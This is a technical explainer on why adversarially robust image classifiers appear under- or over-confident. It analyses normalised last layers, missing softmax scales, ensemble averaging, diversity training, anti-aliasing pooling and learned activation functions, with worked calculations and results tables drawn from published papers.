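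−log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σₖ exp(s cos θₖ)) ]

where the sum runs over the other classes. The margin lowers the cosine of the true class, so the network must get that class ahead by more than m before the loss treats the picture as correctly classified. The scale multiplies everything before the softmax. For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose s = 15 and m = 0.2. For ImageNet, they kept the margin and lowered the scale to 10.

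### Why combine it with adversarial training?

Pang and colleagues expected normalised features to make the attacks used in training more efficient. A PGD attacker follows the gradient of the loss, and part of that gradient changes the length of the feature vector. Without the constants bₖ, a change in length alone cannot alter the predicted class, so this part of each step is wasted. They tested this by attacking an ordinary WideResNet. One PGD step reduced its accuracy to 67.09%, and two steps to 50.37%. When they normalised the features in the attacker's loss, one step reduced it to 62.89%, and two steps to 33.75%.

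They also expected the network to learn more from hard pictures. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on an easy picture by lengthening the feature vector, and pictures with long feature vectors then dominate the updates. A normalised last layer uses a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so an easy picture soon adds little to the updates. In adversarial training, the hard pictures are mostly the attacked ones, and robustness depends on those.

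An attacker who wants any error will more often make the network mistake a dog for a cat than for a plane. Pang and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes the lengths of the class weights oscillate during training, and that normalising the weights leaves only their directions to learn. The margin then pushes the classes further apart, much as it does in a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that maximises the gap between classes.

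In their experiments on CIFAR-10, neither normalisation did much alone:

| Last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| Normalised features | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Normalised weights | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |

Combining them adds about five points, though the gain shrinks under attacks adapted to the method. Clean accuracy stays within about one point, which would make these four networks well suited to a comparison of calibration, but Pang and colleagues report only their accuracy.

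### A ceiling on confidence

At test time, the paper defines the network's probabilities as the softmax of the cosines, without the margin m or the scale s. The margin can't be used because applying it requires the true label. The scale could be kept, but omitting it changes neither the predicted classes nor the accuracy.

It has a large effect on confidence. The most extreme case is a picture whose feature vector points exactly along the weight vector of one class and exactly away from the other nine. The cosines are then 1 and nine times −1, and the confidence is

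e / (e + 9e⁻¹) = 0.45.

This would require nine classes to share a single weight vector, so no useful classifier can come close. A more realistic arrangement spreads the ten weight vectors evenly, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two. A feature vector that points exactly along one of them then has cosines of 1 and nine times −1/9, for a confidence of

e / (e + 9e^(−1/9)) = 0.25.

No other direction gives higher confidence. Evenly spread weight vectors add up to zero, so the cosines for any picture also add up to zero. If the top cosine is c, the other nine average −c/9, and confidence is highest when those nine are equal and c is 1.

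With more classes, the ceiling is much lower:

| Classes | Ceiling in the extreme case | Ceiling with evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.0027 |

The ceiling also helps to explain why training needs the scale, s, which Pang and colleagues describe as an aid to numerical stability. Without it, the loss on a picture in a ten-class task could never fall below −log 0.25, or about 1.4, if the weights were evenly spread. The gradient of the loss with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. It would be 0.9 for a picture the network could only guess at and still 0.75 for one it had learned perfectly, so easy and hard pictures would count almost equally in training. A scale of 15 raises the ceiling to nearly 1, which allows the gradient for easy pictures to fall almost to zero.

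Experiments with different scales fit this account. The researchers used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. With s = 1, the network reached 89.34% accuracy on clean pictures and 50.33% under PGD. With s = 15, it reached 84.88% and 62.02%. Both figures were lower at s = 20 than at s = 15.

### The calibration error of 70%

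The model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 85.14%. With evenly spread weights, its raw cosines can only produce confidences between 0.1 and 0.25. Accuracy almost certainly exceeds confidence in every bin, so the ECE of 0.70 is the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and the average confidence is about 0.15.

This number is good evidence that Croce and colleagues measured the model without s. If the nine losing classes have equal cosines, a confidence of 0.15 means that the winning class's cosine is 0.46 higher than theirs. With s, which multiplies the cosines by 15, the same confidence would mean a difference of only 0.03, which is implausibly small for a network that was trained with a margin of 0.2 and is right 85% of the time.

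The code for *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) includes a WideResNet with a normalised last layer. This layer divides the features and class weights by their lengths and returns the cosines with no scale. The missing scale doesn't affect the RayS attack, which needs only the predicted class, but applying a softmax to the output gives very low confidences.

Under this convention, ECE is not a useful measure of quality. A network with evenly spread weights that classified every test picture correctly would have an ECE of at least 0.75. Among normalised networks, a higher ECE would mostly indicate higher accuracy.

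The twin that Grabinski and colleagues trained without adversarial examples also had unusually low confidence, which is another sign that the last layer is responsible. This twin is only 76.30% accurate, against 95.46% for a network of the same depth and width with an ordinary last layer. Grabinski and colleagues describe training with the standard log loss and mention neither a scale nor a margin, so they may have trained the twin on raw cosines, which would have kept its loss high throughout. That probably doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, because the TRADES network with s = 1 reached 89.34%.

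### One network at two scales

Suppose a normalised network classifies one picture correctly with a cosine of 0.6 for the winning class and −0.05 for each of the other nine. It misclassifies another picture, with cosines of 0.35 for the winning class, 0.30 for the runner-up and −0.08 for the remaining eight. To get averages for a whole test set, suppose also that 85% of the pictures are like the first and 15% like the second:

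| | s = 1 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.18 | 0.9995 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Average confidence | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.68 | +0.10 |

The network is extremely under-confident at one scale and over-confident at the other, although its weights and predictions are the same. Multiplying by s is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/s, so the two columns differ only by a shift in confidence. A temperature of 0.14 would bring the average confidence in the left column to 0.85, and a temperature of 2.1 would do the same in the right column. Both columns would then have a confidence of 0.92 for the correct prediction and 0.48 for the wrong one.

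Grabinski and colleagues write that models like this one are "under-confident in their correct predictions" and tend to be comparably confident when wrong. This describes the left column accurately, but with ten classes and evenly spread weights, the ceiling guarantees it. Confidence cannot exceed 0.25 on correct predictions or fall below 0.1 on wrong ones, so the average for correct predictions can be at most 0.15 higher than the average for wrong ones. In the right column, the same pair of predictions is 0.33 apart. The remark is therefore weak evidence of whether the network's confidence can identify its errors. An AUROC would measure this, but Grabinski and colleagues do not give one for this model.

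Even an AUROC computed from the raw cosines could mislead, because such a large change of scale can alter how pictures rank by confidence. Suppose one picture has cosines of 0.60 for "cat", 0.55 for "dog" and −0.14 for every other class, and another has 0.45 for "ship" and −0.05 for every other class. The raw cosines give the first picture a confidence of 0.17 and the second 0.15. At s = 15, the confidences are 0.68 and 0.995, which seems a more sensible order, since the network barely favours "cat" over "dog" in the first picture. A fair comparison of rankings would use each network's fitted temperature.

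Croce and colleagues plot the ECE of each model after rescaling but do not state the RobustBench model's value in the text. Their grid search was fine enough to find the temperature of about 0.12 that such a model should need. That temperature would remove the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of the 70% error. Any remaining error would come from some bins being too confident and others not confident enough.

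This model, the most under-confident in the collection, may well be over-confident at the scale it trained with. At s = 15, a lead of 0.46 over nine equal competitors gives a confidence of 0.99, well above the accuracy of 0.85. The estimate is rough because it treats every picture as average and ignores close competitors, which would lower the figure. Still, the model's measured under-confidence reflects the missing s more than the network itself.

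### What a temperature cannot undo

Feature normalisation acts like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, equal to the length ‖z‖ of its feature vector. If the last layer has weight vectors of length one and no bias terms, dividing the features by ‖z‖ divides all of that image's logits by ‖z‖. The predicted class stays the same, but confidence falls more for images with long feature vectors than for images with short ones. A single temperature applied to all images cannot reverse this, because normalisation removes the information about length.

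In this example, the losing classes have equal cosines, and the normalised layer uses s = 10:

| Picture | Lead of the top cosine | Feature length | Confidence, ordinary layer | Confidence, normalised layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.3 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The ordinary layer assigns higher confidence to B than to A, and the normalised layer reverses that order. Normalisation therefore improves the ranking if only A is correct and worsens it if only B is correct.

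Removing feature lengths may lower AUROC. Pang and colleagues argue that ordinary training lengthens the feature vectors of easy pictures, which a network is more likely to classify correctly. Length may therefore be a useful sign of correctness at test time, even though they treat it as a distraction during training. But the table holds the angles fixed, whereas a network trained without feature lengths can encode information only in the angles. Those angles may come to include the information that the lengths would have carried, so the net effect on AUROC is hard to predict.

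Weight normalisation probably matters less for calibration on CIFAR-10. It removes differences in scale between classes, and Guo and colleagues found these differences were small when they fitted a separate multiplier for each class. But they studied ordinary networks, and the uneven attacks that Pang and colleagues describe might create larger differences in robust networks.

The margin distorts confidence in a way that one temperature can't fully correct. This is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind belong to class 1 with probability q, and let d be the difference between the two scaled logits. With s = 15 and m = 0.2, the margin lowers the true class's logit by 3, so the average loss on these pictures is

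q log(1 + e^(3 − d)) + (1 − q) log(1 + e^(3 + d)).

The loss is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = (1 + e^(d − 3)) / (1 + e^(−d − 3)).

Without the margin, the 3s would become zeros and the right side would simplify to e^d. The network would then do best by giving the true probability. With the margin, it does best by exaggerating:

| True probability | Confidence at s = 15 | Confidence after a temperature of 3 |
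|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.88 |

A temperature of 3 corrects the middle row but leaves the network over-confident about doubtful pictures, which would need a temperature of 5.7, and under-confident about clear ones, which would need 2. The order of the rows never changes, so in this simple case the margin does not harm the ranking, and a correction more flexible than a single temperature could repair the calibration.

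A real network will not reach this ideal minimum, and adversarial training pushes confidence on clean pictures in the opposite direction, because it fits confidence to attacked ones. The size of the distortion in practice is therefore uncertain, but the margin does affect what the network learns. In the TRADES experiments, raising the margin m from 0 to 0.2 improved clean accuracy from 82.53% to 84.88%, and raising it to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 74.71%.

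At s = 15, the fixed scale gives negligible protection against over-confidence. It prevents a normalised network from enlarging its logits indefinitely as it overfits, but with evenly spread weights the highest possible confidence is still within a millionth of 1. The network can therefore become over-confident by improving its angles on the training pictures. Only a much smaller scale would impose a meaningful limit, and in the experiments with TRADES smaller scales reduced robust accuracy.

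### Comparisons with and without normalisation

Testing whether normalisation only shifts confidence requires the same network trained with and without a normalised last layer. Pang and colleagues trained suitable pairs but did not measure their confidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) also compares networks with and without normalisation on several datasets, but it too reports only accuracy.

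The clean accuracies that Fakorede and colleagues list suggest that such a comparison would be worthwhile:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | With hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.28% | 86.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.02% | 55.29% |
| TinyImageNet | 49.20% | 48.91% |

The accuracies within each pair differ by less than one point, so a difference in log loss after rescaling would be hard to attribute to accuracy. The raw ECE would also be useless here. Without s, the normalised CIFAR-100 network's confidence could not exceed 0.07, so its ECE would be at least 0.48.

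Fakorede and colleagues also propose a variant that drops the margin, keeps s = 15 and adds two penalties to the loss. The first grows with the angle between an attacked picture's features and the weight vector of its true class. The second grows with the cosine between each class's weight vector and its nearest neighbour, which pushes the weight vectors towards an even spread. For the raw cosines, this pushes the ceiling on confidence towards 0.25. The variant could help separate the effect of normalisation from that of the margin, but measurements of confidence are missing here too.

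A related technique, logit normalisation, leaves the features and class weights alone and divides the vector of logits by its length during training. If the result has length one, the highest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.24, almost the same ceiling as before, so this method also needs a scale. It also discards the original length, which differs from picture to picture. People usually use logit normalisation to curb over-confidence in ordinary networks, whereas most robust networks for CIFAR-10 are under-confident on clean pictures. A benefit in ordinary networks would therefore not show that robust ones benefit once each has its own temperature.

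The closest thing to a matched pair among the public models is Pang and colleagues' network and one by Rice and colleagues with an ordinary last layer. Grabinski and colleagues include both in their collection. Both are WideResNets of the same depth and width, and their accuracies are almost identical:

| Last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
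| Normalised (Pang and colleagues) | 85.14% | 53.74% |

The two groups trained their networks separately, so a difference in calibration could also come from their training recipes. But computing the existing networks' rescaled ECE, log loss and AUROC would take no new training.

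## What does averaging several networks do to confidence?

An ensemble combines several networks' outputs for the same picture into one answer, usually by averaging their class probabilities. Grabinski and colleagues found two low-confidence outliers, a network with a normalised last layer and an ensemble of three networks. Averaging lowers confidence, but only slightly when the members are accurate, so this ensemble's low confidence probably has another cause. Averaging can also make confidence more useful for identifying errors, whereas fitting a temperature has little effect on that.

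### Why an average is less confident

Suppose three networks assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and each assigns the rest to "dog". The third network predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.7, so the networks' mean confidence is 0.83. The averaged probability of "cat" is 0.70, so the ensemble's confidence is only 0.70.

The same happens whenever members disagree. If there are M members and pₘⱼ is the probability that member m gives class j, then

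maxⱼ (1/M) Σₘ pₘⱼ ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxⱼ pₘⱼ.

The left side uses the same class for every member, while the right side uses each member's own top class. The two sides are equal only if all members share a top class.

There is also a limit to the drop. The ensemble's confidence is at least the average probability that its members give the true class. A member that is right gives the true class its full confidence, so only the members that are wrong contribute to the drop, and none contributes more than its own confidence divided by M. Over a whole test set, the average drop is therefore at most

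(1 − A) × o

where A is the members' average accuracy and o is their average confidence on wrong predictions. For ordinary networks with A = 0.95 and o = 0.75, the limit is 0.04. For robust networks with A = 0.87 and o = 0.45, it is 0.06.

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so averaging lowers C − A from both ends. Whether this helps depends on where the members started, as these made-up cases show:

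| Members | Members' confidence and accuracy | Ensemble's confidence and accuracy | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-confident | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.95 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Calibrated | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Under-confident | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.88 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Averaging does more than shift confidence, because the drop in confidence varies from picture to picture. Suppose three networks each have a confidence of 0.8 on two pictures. They all choose "cat" for the first, so the ensemble's confidence is also 0.8. On the second, two choose "cat" and one chooses "dog", leaving 0.2 for "cat", so the ensemble's confidence is 0.6. Networks tend to disagree on hard pictures, which they are also more likely to get wrong. If a single member has the same logits on both pictures, no temperature could give them different confidences.

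Because −log p is a convex function of p, the log loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the members' log losses. In the example with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, if the picture shows a cat, the members' average loss is 0.47 and the ensemble's is 0.36. If it shows a dog, they are 1.65 and 1.20. This guarantee still holds if each member gets its own temperature before the averaging, so an ensemble's advantage over its average member is more than a shift in confidence. But the ensemble may not beat its best member, or a single larger network that needs as much compute to run, and some of its advantage comes from higher accuracy. An ensemble can also have a lower log loss but a higher ECE than its members.

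### Averaging logits, and when to rescale

Some ensembles average the logits before applying the softmax. In the two-class example, the log-odds of "cat" are 2.20, 2.20 and −0.85. Their mean is 1.18, which gives a confidence of 0.77, compared with 0.70 from averaging the probabilities.

Averaging logits can make an ensemble more confident than any of its members. Suppose one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. Averaging the probabilities leaves the confidence at 0.60, but averaging the logits raises it to 0.69. Averaging logits is equivalent to multiplying the members' probabilities, taking a root and normalising the result, so a class keeps a high probability only if every member gives it one. Here the networks agree on the top class but disagree on the runner-up, so the other two classes lose probability to the top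 one. Averaging logits may therefore be the better choice when the members are under-confident. The guarantee about log loss also applies to it.

Temperature scaling before or after averaging gives the same result when the ensemble averages logits and all members share one temperature, but the order matters when it averages probabilities. Fitting a temperature to each member separately can produce calibrated members, but the average of their probabilities will then tend to be under-confident, as in the middle row of the table. Rescaling after averaging means dividing the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by a temperature T and applying the softmax. With T = 0.5, the ensemble's 0.70 would become 0.84.

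Rahaman and Thiery recommended this order in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021). For networks trained on little data, they found that rescaling after averaging could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble.

### Ensembles of ordinary networks

Most of the evidence comes from deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Engineers train one architecture several times from different random starting weights, then average the predicted probabilities. The original method could also include adversarial examples in training to smooth the networks' predictions, but later work on calibration mostly used ordinary training.

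Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared a deep ensemble with single networks of the same architecture, a WideResNet:

| Model | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Ensemble, not rescaled | 0.90% | 2.21% |

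On CIFAR-10, fitting a single temperature lowered ECE as much as training several networks. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's ECE was about two points lower than the rescaled single network's, which suggests that averaging did more than shift confidence. This evidence is weak, though. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had an ECE of only 1.26% after temperature scaling, so the rescaled network's 4.26% here may partly reflect a poorly fitted temperature. The table also has no rescaled ensemble, so it doesn't compare the two models on equal terms.

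Another experiment in the same paper shows how much depends on the members. Qin and colleagues built ensembles of five networks and varied the labels used in training. Some networks trained on ordinary labels. Others trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class a little below 1 and so discourages high confidence. For a third group, the researchers chose the amount of smoothing according to how easily an attacker could change the prediction. They tested all of them on pictures with noise, blur and similar corruptions, where ordinary networks are badly over-confident:

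| Labels in training | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, ensemble | ImageNet, one network | ImageNet, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.7% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Smoothed | 10.1% | 4.6% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Smoothed by vulnerability | 6.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Averaging helped most where the single networks had the largest calibration errors. On ImageNet, the calibration ranking reversed completely, so the best-calibrated networks formed the worst-calibrated ensemble. Averaging would produce this pattern if it lowered confidence by a similar amount whether or not the individual networks were overconfident.

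Qin and colleagues then adjusted the smoothing to the ensemble instead of to each member. During training, they compared the ensemble's averaged confidence with its accuracy on validation images, and gave all five networks the same softened labels. The ECE fell to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.0% on ImageNet, lower than for any ensemble in the table. Rahaman and Thiery used a different method but reached the same conclusion, that the average is what needs to be calibrated.

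Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2021). They used augmentations including mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels and makes each network less confident. Averaging then lowers confidence further, leaving the ensemble under-confident. To address this, they applied mixup only to classes on which the model was over-confident.

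Most robust CIFAR-10 networks are already under-confident on clean images, so averaging their probabilities should worsen raw calibration, even if it improves everything else.

### An ensemble of three robust networks

The ensemble among Grabinski and colleagues' outliers comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to know whether a network could learn robust features from pictures without labels. They used three tasks for this: finding the patch that fits a hole in a picture, telling how far someone had rotated it, and working out how someone had shuffled its pieces. For each task, they trained a network on attacked pictures, copied the first three blocks of layers into a ResNet-50, and continued adversarial training on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. The ensemble averages the predictions of the three finished networks:

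| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Missing patch | 86.02% | 51.05% |
| Rotation | 85.66% | 50.40% |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.74% | 48.83% |
| Ensemble of all three | 86.04% | 54.64% |

The ensemble is 3.6 points more accurate than its best member under attack, but barely more accurate on clean images. Averaging also lowers confidence a little on clean images, so it would slightly worsen the clean calibration of an under-confident network.

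Averaging lowers confidence only slightly. The three networks are wrong on about 15% of clean pictures. If their average confidence on those pictures is 0.45, averaging can lower the overall confidence by at most 0.07, which would hardly make a model stand out among dozens of others.

The version that Grabinski and colleagues trained without adversarial examples was also an outlier, so adversarial training can't be the main cause. They attribute the low confidence to the architecture, which fits the comparison, but averaging doesn't convincingly explain it in this version either. The model's accuracy on clean pictures is above 85%. If its three members trained separately and are about as accurate as the whole, averaging could again lower confidence by only a few hundredths, or by at most 0.15 even if the members are completely certain when wrong. If they trained together on the loss of their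 average, that loss would have rewarded high confidence in the average itself. In either case, something else about the model's output must be keeping its confidence down.

### A possible second softmax

One candidate is a mismatch between the model and the evaluation. An ensemble that averages probabilities naturally returns probabilities, but most evaluation code expects logits and applies a softmax to whatever it receives. Grabinski and colleagues read confidence after a softmax. If the ensemble had already applied one, the highest confidence it could show, with averaged probabilities of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine, would be

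e / (e + 9) = 0.23.

This would explain why both versions have low confidence and why Grabinski and colleagues found them about as confident when wrong as when right, since every confidence would lie between 0.10 and 0.23. The mistake would not show up in the accuracy, because the extra softmax never changes which class scores highest.

It is unclear whether this happened. In the model list published with RobustBench, Croce and colleagues describe the entry as three ResNet-50s, with 86.04% accuracy on clean pictures and 51.56% under AutoAttack, but they don't say whether the model returns logits or probabilities. Anyone who loads it can find out by adding up the ten outputs for one picture, because probabilities always sum to 1 and logits almost never do.

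If the model returns probabilities and the calibration code treats them as logits, the model's ECE on clean images must be at least 0.63, close to the normalised network's 0.70. The 21% average that Croce and colleagues found for robust models could then include a second inflated value.

A temperature would undo most of the effect of a second softmax, though not all of it. In these examples, the nine losing classes have equal probabilities:

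| Averaged confidence | After a second softmax | Temperature that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

A single temperature of about 0.19 would roughly restore the averaged probabilities, and taking their logarithm before the softmax would restore them exactly, with no fitting. The low confidence would then not be evidence about averaging or robust networks.

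Applying a second softmax during training would do more harm. Suppose a picture could plausibly belong to two classes, and the network minimises the log loss of the second softmax's output. The two classes' outputs can differ by at most 0.15, when the averaged probabilities are 1 and 0. If one class is more likely than the other by more than that, say 0.6 against 0.4, the loss is lowest when the averaged probabilities are 1 and 0. An ordinary ensemble trained this way would output confidences below 0.23, although its averaged probabilities were over-confident. This may describe the ordinary version of Chen and colleagues' ensemble, if Grabinski and colleagues applied the standard log loss to an output that was already a set of probabilities.

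None of this shows whether averaging improves how well robust networks rank their predictions by confidence. The guarantee about log loss does not extend to AUROC, which measures that ranking. Chen and colleagues report only accuracy, and Grabinski and colleagues give no AUROC for the ensemble. The downloadable model should contain the ensemble's three members, so anyone could compare them with the ensemble after rescaling.

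### Ensembles trained to disagree

Networks that train in similar ways share many weaknesses. Chen and colleagues attacked the ensemble member that had learned from missing patches, and it misclassified 48.95% of the altered pictures. The other two members misclassified about 39% of the same pictures, compared with about 15% of clean ones. An attack on one member therefore often works on the others, and averaging gives less protection than it would if their errors were unrelated. Several training methods make the members differ more, and these methods affect confidence in different ways.

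Adaptive diversity promoting, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019, acts on confidence directly. Its loss sums the members' log losses and subtracts two rewards. One is proportional to the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures how evenly those probabilities are spread over the classes. The other grows as the members put their probability on different wrong classes.

The effect of the entropy reward is easy to calculate if we leave the other reward aside. Take three members that give the same probabilities, ten classes, and an entropy reward with a weight of 2. If the network can recognise a picture with certainty, the loss is

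−3 log p − 2H(p)

where p is the probability of the true class and H(p) the entropy when the other nine classes share the rest equally. It is lowest at p = 0.59. Even an ensemble that had learned the task perfectly would do best by reporting a confidence of 0.59. Solving the same problem for less certain pictures gives:

| True probability of the top class | Confidence with the lowest loss | After a temperature of 0.55 |
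|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The order of the rows stays the same, and a single temperature removes most of the under-confidence. In this idealised case, the entropy reward does little more than shift confidence. The ensemble's low confidence would not be evidence that it separates mistakes from correct predictions any better.

Rewarding the networks for choosing different wrong classes could improve accuracy as well as the level of confidence. Suppose three networks misclassify a picture, each giving 0.5 to a wrong class and 0.4 to the true one. If they all choose the same wrong class, the ensemble is wrong with a confidence of 0.5. If they choose three different ones, each wrong class averages less than 0.25, and the ensemble is right with a confidence of 0.4. Diversity then raises accuracy but also adds under-confident correct predictions,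 so AUROC could rise or fall.

DVERGE, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, has no term for confidence in its training objective. It constructs pictures that look like one class to a person, such as a ship, but produce internal features in one of the networks much like those of another class, such as a cat. The other networks then learn to classify the picture as a ship. The members should disagree on such pictures, which lowers the averaged confidence when an attack fools only some of them. On clean pictures, where the members mostly agree, the averaging inequality predicts little change. Any larger drop in confidence on clean pictures would have to come from the members themselves, which train on deliberately confusing pictures, as adversarially trained networks do.

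TRS, from a different group led by another Yang in 2021, penalises members whose loss gradients with respect to the picture point in similar directions, because an attack that follows one gradient would then raise the other's loss too. It also penalises large gradients near each training picture, which makes the members smoother. Smoothness is connected with confidence, as in adversarially trained networks, whereas gradient direction need not be. TRS may therefore lower each member's confidence before any averaging, and temperature scaling could undo much of that.

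The papers that introduced these three methods focus on accuracy under attack and on how often attacks transfer between members. A test of whether diversity improves calibration would compare each diverse ensemble with an ensemble of equally robust members trained without the diversity term, after fitting a separate temperature to each ensemble. A comparison with a single network would mix the effect of diversity with that of averaging.

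Some methods with "ensemble" in their name do not average networks at test time. Chen and colleagues also trained one shared network on their three unlabelled tasks at once, with a reward for gradients that point in different directions, and then fine-tuned it into a single classifier. The reward raised the classifier's accuracy under PGD from 49.53% to 52.22% and lowered its clean accuracy from 84.44% to 83.00%. The averaging inequality does not apply to a single classifier, so any change in its confidence would have to come from the features it learned.

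## Do better pooling, activation functions or larger networks improve calibration?

Grabinski and colleagues claim that calibration improves with a pooling layer that shrinks a network's internal images without distorting them, and with an activation function whose shape the network learns. They did not find that a normalised last layer or an ensemble necessarily improved it. Their main numerical evidence is AUROCs, which measure ranking rather than calibration, and the networks they compared also differ in training. The evidence that architecture affects calibration is better for ordinary networks.

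### Pooling without aliasing

A convolutional network turns a picture into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain patterns occur. It halves the height and width of these grids several times before the last layer. It can do this by keeping the largest value in each small block (max pooling), or by computing a convolution and discarding every second value.

Discarding values can cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one. For example, if a row of a feature map is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, but if the picture moves by one position, it gives 0, 0, 0. A grid can only represent waves of up to half a cycle per position, so after halving, a wave of 0.4 cycles per original position becomes indistinguishable from one of 0.1. An attacker's fine, barely visible changes can therefore affect the network as if they were large-scale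 changes to the picture.

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) introduces a layer that shrinks a feature map without aliasing. The layer applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves. It keeps only the low frequencies that the smaller map can represent, then transforms them back into a map of half the height and width. Earlier methods blurred the feature map before shrinking it, which weakens aliasing but doesn't eliminate it. The new layer has no parameters to learn or tune.

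With ordinary training, the layer makes little difference. A PreActResNet-18 had 94.66% clean accuracy with it and 95.08% without, and its accuracy under a very small PGD attack rose only from 7.15% to 10.00%. The benefit appears with a cheap form of adversarial training that uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in which the attacker takes a single step of the full budget. This training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to withstand single-step attacks but has almost no resistance to stronger ones:

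| Pooling, with FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% |
| Blurred | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% |
| Wavelet | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% |
| Low-cut | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% |

These accuracy results affect how to read later comparisons of confidence. A network that has overfitted in this way misclassifies nearly every PGD-perturbed image, so its AUROC under attack depends on a few correct predictions.

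### Activation functions and confidence

An activation function transforms the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always have high confidence on inputs far from their training data.

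A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input by a growing number t, it eventually stays in one region, where the differences between logits grow in proportion to t. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 0.05t, the confidence is 0.62 at t = 10 and 0.993 at t = 100, even though the input may no longer resemble anything recognizable.

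Grabinski and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ReLU raises confidence in general, for both right and wrong predictions, but the result only covers inputs far from the training data. CIFAR-10 test pictures resemble the training pictures, and their colour values are bounded. Most robust CIFAR-10 networks are under-confident on them despite using ReLU. Hein and colleagues also keep ReLU in their remedy, a training method that resembles adversarial training and enforces low confidence far from the data.

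Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced ReLU in order to improve robust accuracy. They first varied the shape of the activation function in ordinary networks. The networks resisted weak attacks better when the function gave positive outputs for negative inputs and had a sharp but smooth bend near zero. They combined these properties in a function they call PSSiLU:

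f(x) = x(σ(αx) − β) / (1 − β)

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The network learns α, which controls the sharpness of the bend, and β, which controls the outputs for negative inputs. All layers share the same two values, so the change adds only two parameters to the network. For large positive x, σ(αx) approaches 1 and the output approaches x, as with ReLU. For large negative x, σ(αx) approaches 0 and the output approaches −βx/(1 − β), which is positive. With β = 0.3, an input of −10 gives about 4.3.

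PSSiLU is therefore also close to linear for large inputs, so the argument about ReLU should apply to it with little change. If PSSiLU improves confidence on test images, its behavior on large inputs is probably not the reason.

Dai and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with different activation functions on CIFAR-10 and six million synthetic images. Under AutoAttack, the ReLU network reached 59.27% accuracy and the PSSiLU network 61.96%. SiLU, a smooth function with a fixed shape, reached only 55.10%, so smoothness alone does not explain the gain. The ReLU network would be the right baseline for a study of confidence, since it differs from the PSSiLU network only in its activation function.

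### How well these networks rank their predictions

Grabinski and colleagues compared each new component with an ordinary network and with another robust network of the same basic architecture. Besides PGD, they used Squares, an attack that makes random square-shaped changes and needs only the network's outputs. The AUROCs are:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
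| PreActResNet-18, low-cut pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
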